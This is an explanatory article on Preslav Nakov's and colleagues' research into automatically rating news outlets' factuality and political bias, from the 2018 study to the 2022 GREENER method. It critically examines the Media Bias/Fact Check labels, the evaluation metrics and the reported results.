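# Preslav Nakov's work on predicting the factuality and political bias of news outlets

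## Why rate whole news outlets, and where the ratings come from

News media profiling is a natural language processing task in which a program rates a whole news outlet, in practice a web domain. The program predicts how reliably the outlet reports facts (its factuality of reporting, here low, mixed or high) and where it sits between left and right (its political bias). Researchers train the program on outlets that people have already rated and test it on other rated outlets not used in training.

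Preslav Nakov, a computer scientist, began studying news outlets at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and later moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. In Qatar he led Tanbih, a project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that aims to show readers what kind of outlet they are reading. The work on outlets supported that project.

Tanbih began as a news aggregator. *Tanbih* (2019) describes a site that groups news into events and gives each outlet a profile covering its predicted factuality, how much propaganda it carries, its political ideology, how it usually frames stories and its stance on particular topics. *Can We Spot the "Fake News" Before It Was Even Written?* (Nakov, 2020) adds that the aggregator mixes Arabic and English news, with machine translation between them, and that Al Jazeera uses its data.

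### Checking the outlet before the story

Nakov's 2020 essay also gives the fullest version of the argument for studying outlets, which starts with speed. Checking a single claim takes time even for a program, because the evidence (how reliable outlets report the claim and how users react to it) has to accumulate first, and the claim spreads in the meantime. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which more than half the sharing of some very viral claims took place within ten minutes of the first post, and another that found false news spreading six times faster than real news.

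People who spread a false story on social media typically link to an article on some website, and there are far fewer websites than articles. In *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018) reason that a website that has published false information before is likely to do so again. If that holds, one can rate the website in advance and look up the rating when its next story appears. Fact-checking organisations already keep lists of unreliable sites, but the lists are incomplete and go out of date quickly, so researchers want a program that can rate outlets nobody has rated yet.

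It is plausible that outlets that have published false information will do so again, and journalists act on this assumption whenever they check the source first, but neither the 2018 paper nor the survey cites a measurement of how often it happens. Nakov also expected bad outlets to remain detectable by their language, because emotional wording gets their stories shared and they would lose reach without it. That argument looks weaker now. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, start from the observation that unreliable sites are getting better at imitating good journalism and that generative AI makes fabricated content harder to flag. They take this as a reason to rate outlets rather than articles. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) also uses ratings of sources, because classifying content is hard to scale and open to adversarial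 manipulation.

An outlet's rating can't show whether a particular article is accurate, because good outlets make mistakes and bad ones are often right. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that low-quality sites frequently reprint Associated Press copy, and the copy is no less accurate there. In May 2021 Nakov told the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula that "good websites might sometimes be wrong as well", and in the essay he calls an outlet's rating an "initial (imperfect) idea" of how far to trust a story. The rating is a prior in the statistical sense, a belief about an article that a reader should hold before looking at it and revise afterwards.

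He writes the idea down as two formulas, which he admits are oversimplifications:

$$\text{factuality}(\text{article}) = \text{reliability}(\text{language}) + \text{reliability}(\text{website})$$

$$\text{factuality}(\text{claim}) = \sum_i \text{reliability}(\text{article}_i)\times\text{stance}(\text{article}_i,\text{claim})$$

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and stance from −1 (the article disagrees with the claim) to 1 (it agrees). Suppose an article with reliability 0.9 denies a claim and another with reliability 0.2 supports it. The sum is −0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, so the claim is probably false. Nakov's commentary goes further and treats agreement from an unreliable article as a sign that the claim is false, whereas in the formula such agreement adds a little support or none.

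The objection is stronger when researchers test a system on single articles. Most work on detecting "fake news" has given every article the rating of the outlet that published it, a shortcut known as distant supervision. Baly and colleagues accept this for training but find it "problematic" for testing, where they want people to label each article by hand. According to the survey, a model can learn to recognise an article's outlet instead of learning anything about its factuality. Such a model will still score well if the test articles are also labelled with their outlets' ratings. The 2018 study avoids this problem by predicting ratings only for outlets.

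### Earlier ways to score a source

Most earlier methods inferred an outlet's credibility indirectly, without anyone having rated the outlet. One approach checks whether the outlet agreed or disagreed with claims that fact-checkers have already settled, assuming that reliable outlets agree with true claims and disagree with false ones. This works only if the outlet has covered some of those claims, and a small local site may have covered none. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues proposed another approach, Knowledge-Based Trust, in 2015. As Baly and colleagues summarize it, a trustworthy source is one that contains very few false facts.

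For political bias, the survey cites an index that Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro published in 2010. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that members of one party used more often than members of the other. Republicans favoured "death tax" and "war on terror", while Democrats favoured "estate tax" and "war in Iraq". They then scored the slant of 433 newspapers by how often each used such phrases in its news coverage. Anyone with the same texts can recompute an index like this, but it measures only wording. A newspaper can also show bias in the stories it chooses or the space it gives each party, and its wording does not show whether its facts are right.

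Baly and colleagues instead took human ratings of whole outlets as the correct answers and trained a classifier to reproduce them. The ratings came from the US website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which most later studies in this line also use. A perfect score in these studies therefore means that the classifier agrees with MBFC on every outlet tested.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check rates an outlet

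Dave Van Zandt founded MBFC in 2015 and owns it. Its about page, *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven*, names four researchers and mentions volunteers and paid contractors. Van Zandt has the final say on all of MBFC's more than 11,000 ratings.

Until 2025, MBFC calculated an outlet's bias score by averaging four scores from 0 to 10, for biased wording, factuality and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces MBFC's own example from 2024, in which CNN received 4, 4, 9 and 5. The average was 5.5, or "Moderate Left Bias". The second 4 was partly for failed fact-checks. Getting facts wrong therefore raised an outlet's bias score, and any study that finds biased outlets to be less factual has to account for this overlap. The labels in the 2018 dataset date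 from this period.

In January 2025 MBFC brought in the more detailed scheme that Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* sets out. Bias now runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Economic positions and social values count for 35% each, balance in news reporting and bias in editorials for 15% each. Factuality runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), with these weights:

| Component of the factuality score | Weight | MBFC's worked example |
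|---|---|---|
| Failed fact-checks, last five years, uncorrected | 40% | 4 |
| Sourcing | 25% | 6 |
| Transparency about ownership, funding, authors | 25% | 7 |
| One-sidedness and omission | 10% | 6 |
| Weighted score | | 5.45 ("mixed") |

Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and may read many more.

The weights produce odd ratings at the extremes. An outlet with ten or more failed fact-checks but perfect marks elsewhere would score 4.0, or "mostly factual". One with no failed fact-checks and the worst marks for everything else would score 6.0, or "mixed". Few real outlets look like either, but these examples show that the rating is a judgement of journalistic practice in which accuracy is one part. MBFC also counts failed fact-checks without adjusting for how much an outlet publishes or how closely fact-checkers watch it.

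Critics have complained for years that the ratings are subjective. The *Columbia Journalism Review*, in *We can probably measure media bias. But do we want to?* (January 2018), called Van Zandt an "armchair media analyst" and warned that such assessments leave room for human bias. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found MBFC in 372 of the 10,642 papers they collected. In their view, none of the 372 adequately described it as one person's opinions. They also note that before 2025 the substantive description of MBFC's method was 804 words long. MBFC still releases only broad categories, not the underlying scores, and the categories cover unequal ranges of the scale. The researchers also argue that the left-to-right scale grew out of a long conservative campaign to discredit the American press as liberal.

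"One person" is somewhat unfair because MBFC has named researchers, although one person does decide the ratings. The complaint about procedure is harder to answer. MBFC's published method does not mention two reviewers rating the same outlet independently, so outsiders cannot tell how often a second reviewer would reach the same result. MBFC says its work is not scientifically conclusive and tells researchers not to describe it as a conventional fact-checking organisation. It also cites the figure of 372 papers as evidence of its "broad use and recognition". It acknowledges that its bias scale is still tailored mainly to US politics, which makes the scale an awkward fit for an aggregator built in Qatar for readers of Arabic and English.

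The database is also not a random sample of the news. MBFC rates outlets that users submit or that its staff come across. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*, the database listed 1,231 right-leaning outlets and 527 left-leaning ones of low credibility in July 2026. MBFC attributes the gap to more submissions of right-leaning sites, to networks of more than 1,000 sites that often mimic local newspapers, and to false reporting on subjects such as vaccines and climate. If a classifier is trained on these data, most of the unreliable outlets in its training set will be right-leaning.

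### Do other raters agree?

A loose procedure can still produce sensible ratings, and one way to check is to compare them with ratings based on other criteria. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. The largest set came from NewsGuard, a company that scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. It had rated 8,178 domains, 1,691 of which MBFC had also rated. The other five came from MBFC, the rating company Ad Fontes Media, a panel of eight professional fact-checkers who judged 60 sites, a compilation by Jana Lasser and colleagues, and the Iffy index of unreliable sources.

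Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. For MBFC and NewsGuard, David Broniatowski and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.81 in a 2022 study of links on Twitter and Facebook. This agreement is good evidence that MBFC's ratings are not just one man's opinions. However, the six sets are not fully independent, because the Iffy index consists of sites that MBFC rates as having low credibility. Raters may also share a bias, which comparing their ratings would not reveal.

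Lin and colleagues then combined the sets of ratings into a single score for each outlet. They filled in each rater's missing ratings by statistical prediction and extracted the one dimension that best summarises all the ratings, which accounts for 68% of the variation. Out of several filled-in versions of the data, they kept the one in which the raters correlated most highly, so the combined data probably overstate how much the raters agree. Other researchers have still adopted the score. Keßler and colleagues, for example, use it as their correct answers.

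Raters whose scores correlate highly can also disagree widely about individual outlets. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning site Common Dreams gets 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Before It's News gets 0.42 from MBFC and 0 from NewsGuard. Cut-off points add to the problem, since 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated fall below 0.60, against 29% of those in the Ad Fontes set. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, which compares successive versions of NewsGuard's database, finds that continuous scores give stable results over time while two-way labels can distort trends. The raters agree well enough to separate Reuters from Natural News, but whether an outlet is "mixed" or "high" is much less certain, and a three-way classifier has to learn that kind of distinction.

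In their survey, Nakov and colleagues raise another problem with the "mixed" label. A human rater may apply it because an outlet failed two or three fact-checks, but a program could follow the same reasoning only if its sample included those articles. If an outlet has published 1,000 articles and three are false, a random sample of 100 will miss all three about 73% of the time. A program that still labels the outlet correctly is probably relying on something else, such as the outlet's style or reputation. Nakov and colleagues add that ratings change when outlets respond to fact-checkers, so the correct label can change over time. MBFC's change of method also affects the labels. Under the 2025 weights, an outlet with three failed fact-checks and otherwise perfect marks scores 1.2, which counts as "high".

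### How the studies keep score

The studies report several measures. The majority baseline is the score a system would get by always giving the most common answer. In the 2018 dataset, which contains 256 outlets of low factuality, 268 of mixed and 542 of high, that answer is "high".

Accuracy is the share of correct answers: 542 out of 1,066, or 50.84%.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores calculated separately for each class. Precision is the share of a system's "high" answers that are right, here 50.84%. Recall is the share of truly high outlets that the system finds, here 100%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 67.41%. The system finds no "low" or "mixed" outlets, so its F1 for each of those classes is zero. The average over the three classes is 22.47%, far below the accuracy.

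Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of steps between the predicted and correct classes on the ordered scale of low, mixed and high, so lower is better. A system that always answers "high" is two steps off for each of the 256 low outlets and one step off for each of the 268 mixed outlets, a total of 2 × 256 + 268 = 780 steps. Divided by 1,066 outlets, that gives an MAE of 0.73. Always answering "mixed" would halve the accuracy, to 25.14%, but barely change the MAE, to 0.75, because no answer would be more than one step off.

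## The 2018 study: 1,066 outlets and five kinds of evidence

Labeling every outlet "high" for factuality would be correct for 50.84% of the 2018 dataset. Baly and colleagues tried to beat that baseline with five kinds of evidence that a program can collect automatically: an outlet's articles, its Wikipedia page, its Twitter profile, the structure of its URL and its web traffic.

### The outlets and their labels

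MBFC covered more than 2,000 sites at the time. The researchers kept the 1,066 that had both a factuality and a bias rating, or for which they could easily infer a missing one, for instance by counting satire sites as low in factuality. MBFC rated few outlets "very high" in factuality, so the researchers merged that class with "high", which gave the Associated Press and NBC News the same label.

For bias they kept seven points, and the outlets are spread unevenly across them:

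| Extreme left | Left | Centre-left | Centre | Centre-right | Right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 168 | 209 | 263 | 92 | 157 | 156 |

With only 21 outlets on the extreme left, a classifier has little chance to learn what such outlets look like.

### What the program collects

**Articles.** The researchers downloaded 10 to 100 articles from each site, 94,814 in all, or about 89 per outlet. They described each article with 141 numbers, using a feature set that Horne, Khedr and Adalı had assembled in *Sampling the News Producers* (2018) from earlier research on fake news, clickbait and political bias. Many of the numbers are counts of pronouns, function words such as "the" and "of", emotional words, words that signal bias, and words tied to moral concepts such as care or loyalty. Others come from small classifiers that estimate how subjective a text is or whether a headline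 is clickbait. The set also includes Facebook shares, comments and reactions.

A standard readability formula, which gives the US school grade needed to follow a text, is typical of the set:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

An article with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.91, or roughly tenth grade. The score depends only on these two averages, so it doesn't measure whether the article is true.

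The researchers calculated the 141 numbers separately for headlines and article bodies, then averaged them over all of an outlet's articles. Averaging discards useful information about how much an outlet's articles differ from one another. Horne and colleagues found that articles on the sites Liberty Writers and Newslo varied far more in style than those in *The New York Times* or on PBS, and suggested weak editing, or a mix of invented and copied stories, as possible reasons.

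**Wikipedia.** An outlet's Wikipedia page may explicitly describe it as satirical or left-wing, and the lack of a page may mean that the outlet is obscure or not credible. The program records whether a page exists and converts the text of each part of the page into numbers by averaging the embeddings of its words. A word embedding is a list of 300 numbers, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. About 64% of the outlets had a page.

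**Twitter.** Baly and colleagues expected established outlets to have older, verified accounts with more followers and posts, a stated location, and a link to the outlet's own site. The profile description might also declare a political allegiance. The program searched Google for each outlet's account and found one for 94% of the outlets. A search for a site imitating ABC News could return the real ABC's account, so the program also checked whether the profile linked back to the outlet's site.

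**Web address.** Phishing sites often have long addresses full of digits and hyphens, or imitate a well-known name. The program uses 12 features of the address, including whether the site is on a free blogging platform and whether the address has a special ending, such as ".gov", which government sites use, or ".co", which often imitates ".com".

**Traffic.** The study's only measure of traffic was a number based on the site's position in Alexa's global ranking of more than 30 million websites. Dubious sites may appear and disappear in recognisable patterns, but detecting them would require much more data.

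### From web pages to a rating

For Patriots Voice, for example, which is labeled "low", the program downloads the articles, calculates their features and averages them. It finds no Wikipedia page. Its Twitter search returns an account called "pegidaukgroup", and because that name is unlike the site's own, the check on the profile's link is useful here. The site's address ends in ".info" and contains a 13-letter section, which counts as long because it exceeds ten characters. The program then joins all these results into one list of at least 763 numbers, going by the sizes that Baly and colleagues give for each group of features.

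An SVM compares this list with those of outlets whose ratings it already knows. The version that generally worked best measures the similarity of two outlets, $x$ and $y$, as

$$K(x,y)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the distance between their lists and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical lists score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. In training, the SVM gives weight to the outlets that help fix the boundaries between classes. It then rates Patriots Voice according to its weighted similarity to those outlets.

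The researchers trained separate classifiers for factuality and bias and tested both on unseen outlets using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the outlets into five groups, trained on four (about 853 outlets) and predicted the ratings of the fifth (about 213), repeating this until every outlet had a prediction. They chose $\gamma$ and the other settings to maximize macro-F1, using only the training outlets.

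This procedure keeps an outlet's own label out of its prediction, but it doesn't make the outlets independent of one another. Horne and colleagues found groups of conspiracy sites that published the same articles word for word, often under the same author's name. If one such site is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier may be recognising text it was trained on, and it would do worse on an outlet whose content doesn't closely resemble that of any of the 1,066.

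The study is also hard to reproduce exactly. Its public repository, *News Media Reliability*, provides labels, fixed five-way splits and code. However, the repository's article features for the 2018 paper are labelled "GloVe", the name of a set of word embeddings, while the paper describes 141 stylistic measures. Embeddings capture what an outlet writes about as well as how it writes. The repository also lists no file for traffic rank.

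### Results

These are the 2018 scores for each kind of evidence alone and for the full system. Higher is better except for MAE.

| Evidence | Factuality: accuracy | Factuality: macro-F1 | Seven-point bias: accuracy | Seven-point bias: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 50.84% | 22.47 | 24.67% | 1.39 |
| Traffic rank | 50.75% | 22.46 | 25.70% | 1.38 |
| Web address | 53.28% | 39.30 | 23.64% | 1.65 |
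| Twitter profile | 54.78% | 48.23 | 27.77% | 1.58 |
| Wikipedia page exists | 59.10% | 43.53 | 26.83% | 1.63 |
| Wikipedia, all features | 62.29% | 55.52 | 35.93% | 1.51 |
| Article headlines | 59.57% | 53.20 | 37.52% | 1.29 |
| Article bodies | 64.35% | 58.02 | 41.74% | 1.15 |
| Full system | 65.48% | 59.91 | 39.87% | 1.25 |

The full system classified the factuality of 698 outlets correctly, compared with 542 for the baseline and about 686 for a system that used only article bodies. The other kinds of evidence therefore added about 12 outlets, and Baly and colleagues don't report whether that difference is statistically significant.

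A classifier given only whether an outlet had a Wikipedia page predicted factuality correctly for more outlets than one given the entire Twitter profile. It did so even though a yes-or-no feature let it assign at most two of the three ratings in any one round. The researchers had expected this feature to be informative, since trustworthy sites are more likely to have pages. It was little help in predicting an outlet's politics.

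Traffic rank added nothing. Baly and colleagues concluded that they would need more sophisticated traffic features, but their encoding of the rank may also explain this. They used its reciprocal, which turns rank 1,000 into 0.001 and rank 100,000 into 0.00001, so almost every outlet outside the most popular few gets nearly the same value.

Bias was harder to predict. On a seven-point scale, the full system was right 39.87% of the time, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.25 steps. Always predicting "centre" gives an MAE of only 1.39, because the centre is never more than three steps from the correct label. Predictions from Wikipedia features and from Twitter features were both exactly right more often than that baseline, but their MAE was worse.

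The researchers also tried a three-point scale, merging centre-left and centre-right into centre, extreme-left into left, and extreme-right into right. Accuracy rose to 68.86%, mostly because the task was easier. They report a majority baseline of 51.33% for this scale, but their label counts imply 52.91%. The system beat the first figure by 18 percentage points and the second by 16, compared with a margin of 15 on the seven-point scale.

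### Removing one kind of evidence at a time

An ablation study removes part of a system and measures how much performance drops. It can show whether a source of evidence adds anything the others don't. The table gives accuracy for factuality and macro-F1 for all three tasks.

| Removed | Factuality: accuracy | Factuality: macro-F1 | Seven-point bias: macro-F1 | Three-point bias: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
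| Nothing | 65.48% | 59.91 | 37.50 | 61.31 |
| Traffic rank | 65.39% | 59.90 | 37.49 | 61.30 |
| Twitter | 65.10% | 59.52 | 36.88 | 63.27 |
| Web address | 63.32% | 57.23 | 36.60 | 60.93 |
| Articles | 63.13% | 56.15 | 29.95 | 53.67 |
| Wikipedia | 63.23% | 55.93 | 34.75 | 59.92 |

Baly and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that the sources are largely complementary, and for factuality that is mostly right. The exception is Twitter, which performed moderately well alone, but removing it lowered macro-F1 by only 0.39 points, so the other sources must already have contained most of its useful information. The web address was weaker than Twitter when each was used alone, but removing it lowered macro-F1 by 2.68 points. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that articles, Wikipedia and Twitter are the most important sources, in that order.

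A system that used none of an outlet's articles still predicted the outlet's factuality rating correctly 63.13% of the time, just over two percentage points below the full system.

Articles mattered far more for bias, where the case for combining sources is weak. On the seven-point scale, article bodies alone had higher accuracy than the full system (41.74% against 39.87%) and lower mean absolute error (1.15 against 1.25). The full system did better only on macro-F1 (37.50 against 36.63), the measure the researchers had tuned it for. On the three-point scale, dropping Twitter raised macro-F1 from 61.31 to 63.27 and accuracy from 68.86% to 69.89%.

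Extra evidence can make this type of classifier less accurate because every number counts towards the distance between two outlets. The Twitter profile contributes 308 numbers, and if most of them have little to do with politics, they make politically similar outlets look further apart. Because there are almost as many features as training outlets, the SVM can also learn coincidental patterns. Either explanation would fit the results, but the study tested neither.

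### Why style and standing predict a factuality rating

The system never checks an outlet's statements against the facts. The article features mostly describe how the outlet writes, and the remaining evidence mostly concerns its standing: whether it has a Wikipedia page, whether Twitter has verified it, and whether its web address looks professional. The closest thing to a fact-check is the text of the Wikipedia page, where an editor may have written that the site spreads conspiracy theories, in which case the classifier relies on the editor's judgement.

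Style and standing still predict the rating because they tend to accompany it. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) examined this link with 1,627 articles from nine publishers. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each article. Writing style separated extremely one-sided ("hyperpartisan") articles from mainstream ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78. The researchers then tried to separate false or partly false hyperpartisan articles from true hyperpartisan ones. The best F1 was 0.46, below the 0.56 they would have got by calling every article fake.

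Yet hyperpartisan publishers produced 97% of the false or partly false articles in that collection. A program that recognises the hyperpartisan style will therefore pick out the publishers of nearly all those articles. But it can't tell which of these publishers' articles are false, and more than half of them were mostly true. This supports using the same features to rate outlets, but not to judge single articles.

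Newer evidence supports this. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people labelled French articles from propaganda sites and mainstream outlets. They marked about 70% of the propaganda articles as subjective, but at most 30% as containing false information. For mainstream articles, the figures were 20% and 0%. For a classifier trained on such sites, subjective tone will be a much more frequent clue than false information.

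An unreliable outlet that writes soberly would therefore be hard for the 2018 system to catch. If it also had an ordinary web address and a complete Twitter profile, the main remaining evidence against it would come from Wikipedia. Experiments on single articles suggest that a sober style can hide unreliable content. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a study in which language models rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, which lowered the F1 scores of leading detectors by up to 38%.

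An honest local site is also likely to be misclassified as "low" if it is new, has no Wikipedia page and uses some emotional language, because it shares many features with that class. A different system, a fake-news detector tested by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a similar mistake. VentureBeat reported in 2019 that it had labelled an accurate, machine-written explanation of NASA research as fake. The detector judged texts by whether a machine had written them, so it too relied on a sign that often accompanies falsehood.

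### How the authors presented the work

MIT News' *Detecting fake news at its source* announced the study on 4 October 2018, before the team presented it at the conference. It reports accuracies of 65% for factuality and roughly 70% for bias. The bias figure is for the three-point scale, and the release omits both the 39.87% on the seven-point scale and the baselines. Defense One's *New Tool Fights Fake News by Exposing the Websites That Create It* (2018) compared the figures with "a raw guess (50 percent)", which is close to the majority baseline for both tasks.

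Baly told MIT News that about 150 articles were enough to judge an outlet reliably, and the release suggested that the method could help stamp out new fake-news outlets before their stories spread. The paper supports neither claim very well. The team collected at most 100 articles per site and did not test how accuracy changes with the number of articles. New outlets are also the hardest case for a system that relies on an outlet's standing, because even honest ones probably have no Wikipedia page and only a recent Twitter account.

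Some statements about what the system learned also go beyond the published results. According to MIT News, fake-news outlets used more hyperbolic, subjective and emotional language, and left-leaning outlets used more words related to care and fairness. These claims are plausible, but the paper reports one score for all 141 article features together, so it does not show which ones mattered. Nakov added that more credible outlets tended to have longer Wikipedia pages. None of the paper's Wikipedia features records page length, and averaging the word embeddings removes that information.

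In an interview for Popular Science's *This AI can help spot biased websites and false news*, Baly called Wikipedia "very important" and said that lacking a page was associated with unreliability. In the article's own examples, the program uses a label that someone else has already written: *The Onion*'s page identifies it as satire, and the Drudge Report's page describes it as conservative.

Nakov described the system as a work in progress that would be best used alongside traditional fact-checkers, even if its accuracy improved. He suggested that when outlets report differently on a topic, the fact-checking site PolitiFact could immediately look up their scores and decide how much weight to give each version. That fits his view of a rating as a prior, but about one factuality rating in three was wrong, so the scores could do little more than help fact-checkers decide where to look first.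 The suggestion is also slightly circular, because the system learned to reproduce MBFC's ratings, which already draw on failed fact-checks.

Nakov also acknowledged that the left-to-right scale does not work equally well everywhere. In The University Network's *Fighting Fake News by Targeting the Source, Not the Story*, he said that in Eastern Europe the left can be conservative and the right liberal, and that a religious-to-secular scale might suit the Arab world better. The team had already tried predicting left-right bias for 100 outlets in nine languages other than English, including Arabic, Turkish and Hungarian. Nakov said the results were "slightly worse than the English one, but not by much", but gave no figures.

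## Later systems: joint prediction, audiences and links between sites

The 2018 study used separate classifiers for factuality and bias, although the two ratings are related. In MBFC's database, factuality tends to be high for outlets near the political centre and low for those at the extremes. Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Ordinal Regression*, tried to use this relationship by predicting both ratings together.

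### 2019: one model for both ratings

Their method, copula ordinal regression, has two parts. Ordinal regression takes the order of the classes into account. It gives each outlet a single hidden score and cuts the line of possible scores into bands, such as low, mixed and high:

$$P(y\le k)=F(\theta_k-w\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the outlet's list of features, $w$ the learned weights, $\theta_k$ the upper edge of band $k$, and $F$ an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability.

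A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one:

$$P(\text{factuality}\le j,\ \text{bias}\le k)=C\big(P(\text{factuality}\le j),\ P(\text{bias}\le k)\big)$$

Suppose an outlet has a 40% chance of low factuality and a 30% chance of being on the extreme left. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 12%. A copula can raise that to, say, 25% without changing the 40% or the 30%. Walecki and colleagues developed the method in 2016 to estimate facial movements, which also tend to occur together.

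The researchers added auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions the model must make during training. They derived four from the bias label: bias on a five-point scale, bias on a three-point scale, whether the outlet is centrist, and whether it is extreme. They also dropped 117 satire and pseudoscience sites, which have no political perspective, leaving 949 outlets. The number of "mixed" outlets rose from 268 to 282, so some labels must have changed too.

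| System | Factuality MAE | Seven-point bias MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 0.714 | 1.798 |
| Ordinal regression, one task | 0.514 | 1.582 |
| With the other rating added | 0.526 | 1.584 |
| With the best set of added tasks | 0.481 | 1.475 |
| Separate SVMs, same features | 0.450 | 1.184 |

Adding only the other rating improved neither factuality nor bias prediction. Baly and colleagues point out that an outlet with low factuality could be on the far left or the far right, so you can't tell which from its factuality. The questions about centrism and extremity avoid this problem by treating both ends of the political scale alike, and adding both gave the best joint result for factuality. Adding factuality and the two coarser bias scales gave the best result for bias.

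These gains over single-task ordinal regression were statistically significant, but separate SVMs still did better. The researchers call the SVM results "slightly better", which is fair for factuality, but for bias the SVM's error was a fifth lower. The single-task ordinal model was also a weak starting point, because its MAE of 1.582 was almost the same as the 1.59 that always answering "centre" would give on these outlets. The study therefore shows that joint training improved this method, but not that it is the best way to rate outlets. Joint training also relied on a relation between the two ratings that came partly from their overlap in MBFC's old formula.

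### 2020: what outlets write and who reads them

Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020), in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It*, went back to separate SVMs and looked for better evidence. They replaced the averaged word embeddings with BERT, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. They first trained it further on 30,000 articles from 298 MBFC outlets outside their dataset, labelling each article with its outlet's rating. They also analysed the captions and sound of YouTube videos.

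The evidence about audiences was new. For each outlet with a Twitter account, the researchers collected the profiles of 5,000 followers and averaged embeddings of their self-descriptions. They also used Facebook's advertising tool to estimate how many users interested in an outlet were liberal or conservative, and collected counts of views, likes, dislikes and comments from YouTube.

| Evidence | Bias: macro-F1 | Factuality: macro-F1 |
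|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 19.18 | 22.93 |
| 2018 system, retrained | 72.90 | 61.08 |
| Articles (BERT) | 79.34 | 61.46 |
| Outlet's own Twitter profile | 59.23 | 49.96 |
| Twitter followers' profiles | 62.85 | 42.19 |
| Facebook audience estimates | 27.87 | 27.24 |
| Wikipedia page (BERT) | 64.36 | 45.74 |
| Best combination | 84.77 | 67.25 |

Followers' self-descriptions predicted an outlet's politics better than the outlet's own profile did, but predicted its factuality less well. BERT improved bias prediction considerably, but it barely outperformed the full 2018 system on factuality, so a much better representation of the articles did little on its own to improve factuality prediction.

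Macro-F1 for bias on a three-point scale rose from a best of 63.27 in 2018 to 84.77, but nearly half of that rise comes from a change in the data. The researchers considered the labels centre-left and centre-right "ill-defined" and removed the outlets that had them. The 2018 system, retrained after this change, scored 72.90. The removed categories had included NBC News and Gulf News, and a tool for readers would still have to rate such outlets. Baly and colleagues describe their 864 outlets as a reduced version of the earlier dataset, but removing those two categories from the 1,066 would leave only 765, so they must also have added outlets or changed labels.

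The published papers don't make clear which evidence produced the best factuality score. In both the text and the label in their results table, the researchers credit the articles and the outlet's own Twitter profile combined with Wikipedia, and they conclude that Wikipedia matters more than the audience for this task. But the row number the table gives for the added evidence is that of Twitter followers and YouTube statistics, and the number of features also fits those sources. If the row number is right, the combination with Wikipedia scored 65.45 and the one with audience data scored 67.25, which would reverse the conclusion. A 2022 paper that Nakov co-wrote lists the winning combination as articles, Twitter and YouTube.

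### 2022: a graph of shared audiences

The later paper *GREENER* (Shukla, Panayotov and colleagues, 2022) used audiences differently. Its premise is homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another. If similar people read similar outlets, an outlet that shares readers with unreliable sites is probably unreliable too.

The data came from Alexa, a web-traffic company. Alexa's tool listed the four or five sites most similar to any given site, with a score for each. For *The Wall Street Journal*, it returned MarketWatch and CNBC (39.4 each), Bloomberg (35.9) and Reuters (34.5). Alexa based the scores partly on overlapping keywords, so they do not measure readership alone.

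The researchers turned these lists into a graph, with sites as points and overlaps as links. They started with 1,062 outlets from the 2018 dataset, looked up every new site that appeared, and repeated this four times, which produced a graph of 78,429 sites and 377,260 links. Most of the added sites had no rating, but these sites could connect rated outlets that shared no readers directly. As the graph grew, macro-F1 for factuality rose from 45.20 to 60.60, with two-thirds of the gain coming in the first round of expansion.

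Those scores come from Node2Vec, which takes random walks along the links and gives similar embeddings to sites that appear on the same walks. It uses no ratings. The researchers also tried two graph neural networks, which learn from ratings and from Alexa's statistics on each site, such as its traffic rank and how long visitors stay. One of them, GraphSAGE, in its common form updates a site's numbers, $h_v$, as follows:

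$$h_v^{\text{new}}=\sigma\big(W\,[\,h_v,\ \text{mean}_{u}\,h_u\,]\big)$$

The mean is over the site's neighbours $u$, $W$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each of the system's four layers brings in information from one link further away. An unrated site whose neighbours are conspiracy sites therefore ends up with numbers like theirs, and an SVM trained on the rated outlets is likely to label it "low".

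The Alexa data also helped explain why traffic rank had added nothing in the 2018 study. When Shukla and colleagues used the logarithm of the rank instead of its reciprocal, the macro-F1 for factuality rose from 22.46 to 44.81. Knowing only whether Alexa had a figure for the time visitors spent on a site gave 59.47% accuracy, about the same as knowing whether the outlet had a Wikipedia page.

The table gives macro-F1 for each method. GCN, or graph convolutional network, is the other neural network.

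| Method | Factuality, 2018 dataset | Factuality, 2020 dataset | Three-point bias, 2018 dataset | Three-point bias, 2020 dataset |
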